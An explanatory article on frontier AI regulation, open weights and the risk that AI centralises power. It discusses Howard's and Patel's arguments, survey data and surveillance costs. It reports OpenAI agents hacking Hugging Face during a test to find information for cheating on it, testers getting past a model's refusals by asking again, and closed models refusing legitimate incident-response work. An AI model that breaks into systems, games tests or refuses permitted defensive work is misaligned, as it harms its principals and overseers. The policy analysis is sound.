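# AI safety regulation and liberty: the dispute over centralised control of frontier models

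## What centralised control of AI means and whose liberty is at stake

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and governments have disagreed since at least 2023 about how many of the decisions about those systems to leave to the companies. Supporters of binding rules fear catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Opponents fear the rules or the power needed to enforce them, though many people share the fears of both sides.

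The dispute sharpened in 2026. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and Republican and Democratic legislators introduced bills. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

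### Frontier models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, trace this use of "frontier" to a white paper they co-wrote in July 2023, which added the condition that the model could have capabilities that severely threaten public safety. That condition builds part of the case for regulation into the definition. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the plainer sense, which depends on capability alone.

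A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When someone uses a model as a service, the weights stay on the developer's computers, which process her request and send back a reply. The developer can screen or refuse the request, close her account or replace the model overnight. Someone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model herself. She can also retrain it for her own purposes, remove its refusals and study its internals without anyone else knowing. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard bases his case against licensing on this difference.

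Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, credits these models with real benefits: users can keep their data private, and no provider can change or retire the model they use. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Safeguards built into the weights offer only weak protection. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for under $200.

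Full use of near-frontier models does become more widely available, but with a delay. AISI found that two leading open-weight models of 2026 performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. These figures cover only cyber skills, and AISI warns that they do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps closed models made in April 2026.

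Legislators favour compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, as a threshold because they can put a number on it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure, and the European Union's AI Act uses a tenth of it.

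Compute is a crude measure of risk. Anderljung and Korinek call it a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. They also cite an estimate that the compute used to train noteworthy systems grew 4.2-fold a year. At that pace, training runs grow tenfold in about nineteen months, so a fixed threshold that at first covers only the leading developers will soon cover their followers too, unless it is raised.

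### Five kinds of centralisation

Centralisation means that fewer bodies can build, fully use or authorise frontier models. These are three separate changes, and people who argue about "centralised AI" often mean different ones. They may have any of five arrangements in mind.

One dominant model means that most people get their information and advice through the same system, with the same leanings and blind spots. This case fits the definition of centralised control least well, because many bodies might still be able to build a rival. It also does not require a dominant company. If everyone ran copies of one open-weight model, no firm could alter those copies, but whoever trained the model would have set its default behaviour for everyone.

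If one company dominates, it decides who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. Even if it offers ten models, it is the only body able to build at the frontier, and if it keeps the weights closed, it is also the only one able to make full use of what it builds.

Under a single state-run project, the developer of frontier AI would be part of the government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at every kind of task. The merger would remove the rivals with the expertise to expose malpractice, and without rivals the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems to outsiders. A private monopoly could do the same damage, but a state-run project would also be close to the people who command the police and the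 army.

A single regulator with a veto reduces the number of bodies that can authorise frontier models, but not the number that can build them. Howard considers a licensing board a potent form of centralisation, while Forethought treats regulating several projects as an alternative to centralising. Both can be right, because Forethought counts only those who build the models, and Howard also counts those who can permit them.

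One state could be ahead of all others in AI and still have a dozen competing developers at home. The extreme case is a project that reaches AGI first and uses it to gain what *AI centralization and the One Ring* calls "a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, with fast enough progress, other countries would share in power only if that project let them.

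Any of these arrangements could lead to power concentration, where a small group gains control over others and existing checks can no longer correct it. They could also lead to lock-in, where the arrangement becomes practically impossible to undo. Neither outcome follows solely from how many actors are in control.

Whether a law centralises control of AI depends on whether one counts the bodies that build frontier models, those that have full use of them, or those that can authorise their release. A single law can change these numbers in opposite directions. Suppose a country has five frontier developers, each of which decides for itself when to release a model. Parliament passes a licensing law, and all five get licences on condition that they open their weights to vetted university laboratories. The country still has five developers, and more bodies have full use of a frontier model, but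 the number that can authorise a release has fallen from five to one.

The number of builders may also fall below five. Anderljung and Korinek, who favour regulation, concede that the added burden could concentrate the market, and they want governments to offset this by subsidising smaller players and using antitrust powers.

### Forms of regulation, from lightest to heaviest

Regulations differ in how much control they take from developers. Disclosure rules take the least, because the developer still makes every decision but has to publish or report what it is doing. California's SB 53 works mainly this way. According to a California Assembly analysis, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, while those making less than $500 million have to produce a lighter transparency report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the dangers the law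 addresses, including 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in damage, expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that evades its developer's control.

Under liability for harmful use, people who do harm with a model answer for it in court afterwards, and that prospect should make them careful. Making users liable barely affects the companies that build models, but making developers liable could deter a release as surely as a ban if the damages were large enough.

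Mandatory testing moves the scrutiny earlier. The developer has to look for dangerous capabilities or submit to a third-party evaluator, an independent organisation that tests models or audits safety practices. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill announced in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), relies heavily on such organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies training frontier models to write risk plans, report incidents and accept review by independent verifiers. The government would license the verifiers, not the models.

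Under a licensing regime, a developer may not train or release a model without official permission. Unlike a licence for release, a licence for training also restricts research. Anderljung and Korinek propose licensing release and potentially training as well. For the riskiest systems, they suggest requiring companies to prove their models safe enough, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Official control over entry to a market also creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate, for instance by shutting out competitors.

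A halt forbids training, temporarily or permanently, usually above a set level of compute or capability. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Their summary defines it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans.

The order is rough, and real bills mix the forms. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports, and that power belongs near the heavy end. Preferences have also shifted. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* later described an emerging consensus that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which is much closer to disclosure.

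### Liberty as non-interference and as non-domination

On the everyday view, people are free to the extent that nobody gets in their way. Philosophers call this negative liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes as "the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints". On this view, any licensing law reduces liberty as soon as it takes effect, because developers need permission to train models they were previously free to train. That loss may be justified, and the familiar idea of balancing liberty against security fits this view well.

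A rival tradition, called republican (unrelated to the American party), holds that people are unfree when they are subject to someone's unchecked power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a slave whose well-meaning master leaves him alone. He is still a slave, even though hardly anyone interferes with him. The philosopher Philip Pettit turned the idea into a test, which Hamilton (2025) applies to AI in *Digital Domination*. Under this test, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. For Pettit, open doors are not enough; freedom requires "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without penalty.

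That test applies to companies as well as governments. Hamilton uses it against the companies behind social media and advertising algorithms, and it extends easily to frontier models. Suppose a hospital reads its scans with a model that it can reach only through the developer's service, and the developer has never cut anyone off. The hospital has lost no liberty in the sense of non-interference. Whether it is free from domination depends on whether a contract, a court or another supplier would protect it if the developer tried to cut it off.

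Republican political theorists see two ways to reduce a master's domination of others. One is to curb his power, and the other is to make them less dependent on him. Regulation curbs an AI company's power, while rival suppliers and open weights make its customers less dependent on it. Much of the dispute over AI is about which approach to trust.

If freedom means not being subject to unchecked power, a law can add to it by taking such power from a private party, even though every law reduces freedom understood as non-interference. But the lawmaker's own power must also be checked. An office that may refuse a licence for any reason, with no appeal, dominates developers even if it approves every application.

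Discretion alone does not amount to domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Federal Reserve, whose wide discretion need not reduce anyone's freedom if it answers to publicly understood goals. Some philosophers think power is answerable when effective rules that everyone knows constrain it, while others think the people affected must control it. A tightly drafted AI licensing scheme in which the public had no say would satisfy the first group but not the second.

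Critics object that non-domination is just secure non-interference. Non-domination is also insufficient on its own, because a community that regulated every detail of life under rules nobody could abuse would have very little freedom despite being free of domination. So a citizen may have a fair complaint against an AI rule even if no official could ever misuse it.

### Two uses of "AI authoritarianism"

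The phrase "AI authoritarianism" sometimes refers to states using AI to repress people, for instance by having models watch every camera and read every message. Some people instead apply it to AI safety rules, arguing that the rules, or the control needed to enforce them, lead towards authoritarian rule. This argument is the AI authoritarianism charge.

A person can want the state to supervise AI companies under law without wanting it to have the means to punish them for refusing a contract. Wiblin has for years called for more government oversight of frontier AI, but he opposed the Pentagon when it branded Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that bars federal contracts, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (*Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, 2026). Critics called that hypocrisy, but the two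 positions are consistent if the objection is to unchecked power.

Fear of repression can also be a reason to support more laws. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) respond to the same quarrel by calling for new legal limits on military uses of AI, and they warn against assuming that either the Pentagon or the company acts in the public's interest.

### The main positions

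Howard argues that if only a few companies have full access to powerful models, those companies will have more power than a free society can withstand. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a would-be despot could use safety powers against any AI company that defied him. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff says profit and competition make voluntary safeguards too weak, so government must oversee the developers.

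Some would go further and centralise development itself in one national or international project, because they think no private company should control technology of such military importance. Forethought tentatively concludes that such a project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Others want to impose binding rules on developers without giving one office final authority. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, for example, advocates a "competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

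## The case against leaving powerful AI to a few companies

Some people accept that AI could become extremely dangerous but still oppose rules that would keep the best models inside a few approved companies. Howard made their case in July 2023, in reply to the white paper that Anderljung and Korinek co-wrote. He argues that if AI progress stalls, the paper's safety standards and licences would be unnecessary and might protect some firms from competition, which he thinks society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, the same rules would leave it in the hands of very few organisations. The white paper was about this second future, in which Howard thinks its rules would do the most harm.

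### Howard's argument from unequal access

The argument starts with the claim that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help with something harmful, just as nobody can build a general-purpose computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on a guarantee can get it only by keeping the public away from the model itself and limiting them to a narrow service, such as a chat window that the developer controls.

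This step depends on how much safety the regulator demands. Anderljung and Korinek ask for models that are safe enough, and a regulator who tolerated some risk could approve some open releases. Howard answers that an open-weight model can never offer the same assurance as a closed one, because anyone can retrain it after it passes the test.

He then argues that full access brings a growing advantage, because insiders can use the full model to build its successor. Google had already used AI to design better neural networks and to manage energy in its data centres. Companies that serve the public also collect data from their users, which helps them train the next model. Everyone else, including the officials who are supposed to supervise the companies, would see only the restricted service.

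Such a large gap would attract people who want power. A model's weights are a file of numbers, which a thief or a bribed employee would need to copy only once. Rich organisations could train their own models. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the few companies with full access, or in the government offices that decide who gets it. Howard thinks a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for regulatory capture. He expects those left out to turn to violence, unless the surveillance that protects the system makes revolt hopeless.

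Howard calls attempts to confine the models futile because weights leak, yet he also expects confinement to give a few groups overwhelming power. These claims seem to conflict, since weights that leaked to everyone would close the gap in power. He reconciles them by arguing that the copies would go to governments, big companies, organised crime and anyone else willing to break the rules, while the law-abiding public could use the models only through a chat window.

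He proposes giving everyone full access. Some people would misuse it, but most would not, and experts in computer security or biological weapons could use the same models to find threats and counter them. He points to open-source software, which anyone may read and change. Many people once thought that idea crazy too, but such software now runs most websites.

Howard writes that most societies before the Enlightenment kept dangerous tools, such as education and political power, for an elite. Then some thinkers asked what would happen if everyone had schooling and a vote. Their opponents feared ordinary people, and Howard quotes one of them, Joseph de Maistre, who thought man "too wicked to be free". Howard argues that restricting AI to a trusted few would revive that fear, and he calls the result the "Dislightenment".

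The comparison with voting is a good reason to distrust anyone who says the public cannot handle a technology, but it is weaker evidence that wide access to AI is safe. One malicious voter can do very little, because each vote carries only a small share of power. One malicious user of a model that could help design a pathogen might kill a great many people, however decent everyone else is. So supporters of wide access can't rely only on most people being good. They also have to argue that defenders with the same tools can keep up with attackers.

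### Regulating use instead of development

Howard would still regulate what people do with models, mainly by holding users, and not normally the model's developer, liable for harm. High-risk uses such as medicine would get closer scrutiny. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need an audit first. He would also have society protect the points where digital help could lead to physical harm. For example, if criminals could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would rather secure every such printer than restrict all the world's computers.

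He defends the distinction between use and development by arguing that a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this. OpenAI says its models broke in during an internal test, looking for secret information that would help them cheat on it. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models had not yet been released.

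Howard could fairly answer that running a test is a kind of use, but a rule on use would then have to apply inside the developer's laboratory before release, which is much of what he wanted to avoid. Another limit of liability is that no court can collect full damages for a catastrophe if they exceed everything the defendant owns.

### What has changed since 2023

Several of Howard's premises are now out of date. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million and thought hundreds of companies could still afford to train one at over $1 billion. Training an advanced model can now cost billions, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. That makes his fear of concentration more plausible, but it also means that high costs can keep newcomers out of frontier development even without a licensing board.

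In 2023 the best open models matched the cheaper, second-tier commercial models. The best open models now trail the best public models by months, and large companies such as Amazon also publish model weights. The access he feared regulators would take away has grown a great deal.

Howard also wrote that "we have time", citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. That is very hard to defend now. In July 2026 employees of frontier companies organised an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI research may be close to automation. If they are right, Howard's case for waiting is much weaker, but his second step is stronger, because a company whose AI does its research could gain a growing lead over everyone who lacks the same model.

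His description of models as mathematical functions that "don't do anything themselves" is also out of date. It still holds for a file of weights on a disk, but companies now routinely connect models to tools and let them act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took many thousands of separate actions.

### One model's flaws in every product

If only a few companies may build frontier models, most people will rely on the same few systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two security experts whom Howard cites, call this a monoculture. They list worse security among its risks, since an attack that works on one widely used model works on every product built with it. Errors of judgement spread in the same way. If ten employers screen job applicants with the same model, a woman it wrongly rejects is turned down by all ten, whereas if each employer used a different system, she could still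 try the other nine after one rejection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list the power to define acceptable speech and to influence opinions.

Open weights only partly solve the problem of monoculture, since a thousand companies can build on one popular open model and inherit its flaws. Each company can look for those flaws and correct them in its own copy, but nobody can fix every copy at once, as the developer of a closed model can. The monoculture argument most directly supports having several independently trained models, which governments could pursue even if nobody published any weights.

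### Centralisation without regulation

AI may concentrate power even if governments do nothing. Developers get better models by spending more on computers and data, which favours whoever is already rich. AI systems are also easier to command than people. Rulers and employers have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, resign or go on strike. A developer can choose what an AI system learns from, test it in millions of situations and then run as many copies as the developer can afford. Anyone who can buy the work of loyal, capable AI systems needs far fewer people to cooperate.

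According to an analysis cited in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), today's spread of power depends on states and economies needing human labour and consent. As AI reduces that need, strikes, consumer choice and even votes may lose some of their force.

There are two reasons to doubt that this will happen by default. A model costs far less to run than to train, so skills that only the rich could once hire may become cheap for everyone. The argument also depends on AI obeying its developers, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. If developers can't control their systems, how they plan to use them is less of a concern than it would otherwise be, and what the systems might do on their own is more of one.

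Regulation can either concentrate control of AI or spread it. A pause that binds every leading developer gives other developers time to catch up, while one that binds only half of the leaders lets the other half pull ahead. Strict rules in the leading countries could shift development towards countries that are behind. The most worrying design is a panel that must approve each new use of AI and may refuse whatever it thinks inappropriate, because whoever controls the panel can block anything they dislike. If the panel may consider only narrow safety criteria and must rely on objective measurements where they exist, controlling it is less useful to a politician or a company.

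### How experts rank the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

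The experts rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 out of 5 on average, which placed it fourth, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if companies and governments continued as they were, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions, their estimates fell to 11% for power centralisation and 12% for each of the other two.

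Of all the experts, 23.5% named power centralisation among the three risks that worried them most. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

These numbers are good evidence that concern about concentrated power is common among people who study AI risk, but they are much weaker as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The definition of power centralisation also includes unfair distribution of wealth, so the 18% isn't an estimate of the chance of tyranny.

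The panel did not endorse Howard's remedy either. It gave primary responsibility for most of the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Many of these experts evidently fear concentrated power but still want regulators to act.

### The Open Weights letter

In July 2026 much of the technology industry adopted part of Howard's case. Officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese models, whose developers were accused of copying leading American systems. On 22 July more than 200 startups warned the government that a ban could create a monopoly among the AI giants, The Indian Express reports. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, appeared two days later. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes the letter as an effort to prevent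 restrictions.

The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that the list had grown to 235 companies by 2 August. It came to include OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

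The signatories argue that open weights let a university or a small firm use advanced AI without training its own model or paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers need not fear being locked in to a supplier. On safety, they reply that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but they oppose a ban because attackers will have advanced AI and defenders need models of similar strength. They ask the government to fund computing power for startups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

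Most of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers, and startups save money by building on weights they did not pay to train. Michele Catasta of Replit, a signatory that makes coding tools, told Fortune (2026) that a ban on Chinese models would set an awful precedent. Anthropic has an interest on the other side, since it sells access to closed models. These interests mean that the number of signatures adds little to the arguments, though they don't settle whether the arguments are right.

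Howard went much further than the letter's signatories do when he asked what would happen if everyone had the full power of the best AI. The letter contains no promise to publish anyone's best model, and it describes a market in which customers save "frontier-scale capability" for the hardest problems, so OpenAI and Google could sign it without opening their flagship systems. Mozilla, which also signed the letter, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the American government considered a ban and decided against it.

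### The objection that both camps protect corporate power

Some critics on the left reject the choice between open and closed models. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* compares the Open Weights letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories want the United States government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. Truthout predicts a two-tier outcome in which open models spread AI through every workplace and public service, while a few firms keep the most powerful systems and help write the rules for them. Neither letter addresses who should own AI or whether the public may refuse it.

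Critics also object to how developers use the word "open". The Open Source Initiative's definition requires an open-source AI system to come with its weights, its training code and detailed information about its training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met the data requirement. So a user can run and alter such a model without being able to find out how its developer made it.

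People also need more than weights to use a model. Nvidia leads the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. A hospital that downloads a model no longer depends on the model's developer, but it may still rent computers from one of those three cloud companies. Large organisations also have the private data and specialists to get the most out of open models, and Truthout warns that some will use such models to monitor people.

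This is a serious problem for Howard, who tends to treat access to a model as if it were power. Access still has value, because a customer who can move the same model from one cloud company to another has a bargaining position that the user of a closed service lacks. But open weights don't settle who profits or who decides, and Truthout is right that the letter doesn't discuss either question.

### Attackers, defenders and the Hugging Face case

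Critics of open release first point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its safeguards, though this is often unnecessary. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks, the model refused a few of them, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Attackers can use open-weight models too. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a test of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such code for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A defender could use the same model to find the flaws first, but would still have to get the fix onto every user's machine.

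A developer cannot take back a model once it is published, so wrongly publishing one is a worse mistake than wrongly keeping it closed, which the developer can correct later. This is a reason for caution with each new level of capability, but not for keeping every model closed permanently.

Scarce computing power is supposed to limit both the danger and the benefit of powerful AI, but it limits the benefit more. It is a real obstacle for a university that wants to train its own frontier model, and hardly one for a criminal with a few targets. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Forkast. Even at one byte each, they fill 744 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home graphics card holds, but people can rent hardware they can't buy. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network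 cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. In August 2025, Epoch AI also found that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

The best example against leaving powerful AI to a few companies comes from Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes open models. After the July 2026 intrusion, its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Fortune reports that they first tried commercial models, but Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. The material was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the logs, which contained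 stolen credentials, on the company's systems.

A safeguard on a closed model blocked a defender during an emergency, and a model without that safeguard solved the problem. The attacking models were OpenAI's own, which shows that closed weights alone do not make a model harmless.

The case is limited evidence for open release in general. Hugging Face has unusual expertise and hardware, and as a distributor of open models it has a stake in the question. Closed developers could also have helped by giving less restricted versions of their models to security teams vetted before the emergency. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

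The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believes systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls that overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

Both can be right about different defenders. A large software company can use AI to find and fix a flaw, then send the fix to its customers within days. A hospital with old equipment may wait months for one. Kinds of threat probably differ even more than defenders do. Software can be patched, so knowledge of a flaw helps the defender as well as the attacker. Defenders who know how to make a pathogen still need to develop a vaccine and get it to a whole population. The Hugging Face case therefore gives some support to open models with strong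 cyber skills, but almost none to open models that could help with biological weapons.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open model from the date a public closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index of general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for early 2026, and in October it put the lag on cyber skills at six to seven months.

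Open models tend to lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that some developers tune their models to well-known tests.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves fast. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index. In Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by November the leading Chinese model was 18 points behind the leading American one, 47 against 65. The index had changed its methods between those dates, which accounts for some of the difference. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to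 reach nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to advanced chips and American companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

A lag of three to nine months is mostly good news for people who share Howard's fears, because a company that abuses its position today will face competition from a similar free model within the year. But all these figures count from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that its developer may have had the same ability in private for some time before then. The lag would also matter more if AI began to speed up AI research, since a company could then gain far more in six months than it can now.

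People who fear misuse can read the same figures as a deadline for preparing defences. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix the flaws they find before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Rules that apply only to closed models would therefore hold back a dangerous capability for months rather than years. To hold it back longer, governments would have to restrict open releases as well, including those from other countries.

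The lag also depends on a few developers choosing to publish. If they stopped, copies already downloaded would remain but would soon fall far behind. Howard compared open models to open-source software, which thousands of volunteers can keep improving without anyone's permission. Nobody has yet shown that volunteers could do the same for a model that costs billions to train.

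## The case that safety powers would become tools of political control

Howard mainly feared that a few companies would keep the best models to themselves, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more afraid of the government. He published his essay in March 2026, after the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use. He thinks an AI safety law would give officials a far better tool for applying the same kind of pressure.

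### From AI labour to political control

Patel expects that within 20 years, AI systems will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, the government and private business, including soldiers and police. He gives no evidence for the number, but his argument only requires AI to take over enough of the jobs involved in using state force that officials no longer need many people's consent.

Patel then argues that AI multiplies whatever power people already have, and that the government starts with a monopoly on violence. A citizen gets a better adviser, while the government gets soldiers, censors and clerks who never question an order. He would like citizens to be able to use AI to check the state as effectively as the state can use it to watch them, but he doesn't expect this.

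Safety regulation would create a government office that could forbid a model's release but couldn't give the model orders. Patel moves quickly from the power to block models to the power to command them, and leaves out the bargaining that would connect the two. A regulator who can delay a valuable product can hint to its developer that a model that refused fewer official requests would be approved sooner. The federal government can already bargain like this, he points out, because it controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and has contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and funding. An AI regulator would have leverage over the models themselves.

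Patel understands why safety advocates want rules. Precautions slow a company down, so each developer has a reason to skip them unless its rivals take them too. Anthropic's safety roadmap suggests that the most advanced systems may need something closer to nuclear or financial regulation than to the way software is regulated today. Patel thinks that coordinating developers through regulation isn't worth the power it would give the state.

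### Models that criticise tariffs or refuse to spy

Patel objects that the terms such a regulator would apply, such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk", are vague. If a law barred models that pose a mass persuasion risk, and a popular model told its users that the administration's tariffs were misguided, an official could call the model manipulative and block it. The official might never need to, because a developer that saw the danger could train its model to change the subject whenever tariffs came up, and the public would not find out.

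In another of his examples, a model refuses to help with mass surveillance, and the government calls the refusal a threat to national security. The government could go further and ban any model with its own sense of right and wrong, on the grounds that a model that might refuse an order is an autonomy risk. Safety researchers worry about autonomy because they fear losing control of a model. A model that refuses to spy because its developer trained it to refuse is doing what the developer intended, but a loose enough definition of autonomy risk would cover that refusal as well as loss of control.

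Officials have already made similar complaints. Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" through its constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' character. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* connects his remarks to the administration's rules against "woke AI", which it presents as a commitment to political neutrality. Marcus replies in *Is the US military actually afraid of Claude?* that every developer builds guardrails into its models. If so, an official could make the same complaint against any developer he chose.

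These episodes support only part of Patel's case. The Pentagon acted under a law meant to keep Huawei's components out of American military hardware, and it threatened to use a Korean War law as well. Patel infers that a government willing to stretch unrelated laws would do worse with one written for AI. But the episodes also show that officials can pressure developers without any safety law, so rejecting such laws would not remove the danger. The case against a safety law therefore depends on how much power it would add to what officials already have.

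### The cost of watching every camera

Patel gives surveillance as an example of what obedient AI labour would make possible. He writes that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider, and that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. Until now, no agency has had enough staff to go through it all.

He estimates what it would cost to have AI monitor the country's cameras. He assumes 100 million cameras, with a model processing one frame from each every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera a year. At 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the small units in which a model processes text or images), each camera would require about 3.15 billion tokens a year. He prices a good open model at $0.10 per million tokens, so one camera would cost about $315 a year and all 100 million would cost about $31.5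 billion.

Patel rounds this to $30 billion and assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold every year. The bill would be about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He suggests that by 2030, watching the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House.

A tenfold fall is at the top of the fivefold-to-tenfold range that *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Some of the fall comes from competition between sellers, who can't cut their profit margins forever. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same research to separate two more lasting causes for open models. Better hardware cuts the price about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms about 3.2-fold, or 4.2-fold together. The algorithmic figure is very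 uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost in 2028 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, as Patel assumes | $315 million | $3 million |
| Fivefold, the low end for Gundlach and colleagues | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| 4.2-fold, from hardware and algorithms | $1.8 billion | $100 million |
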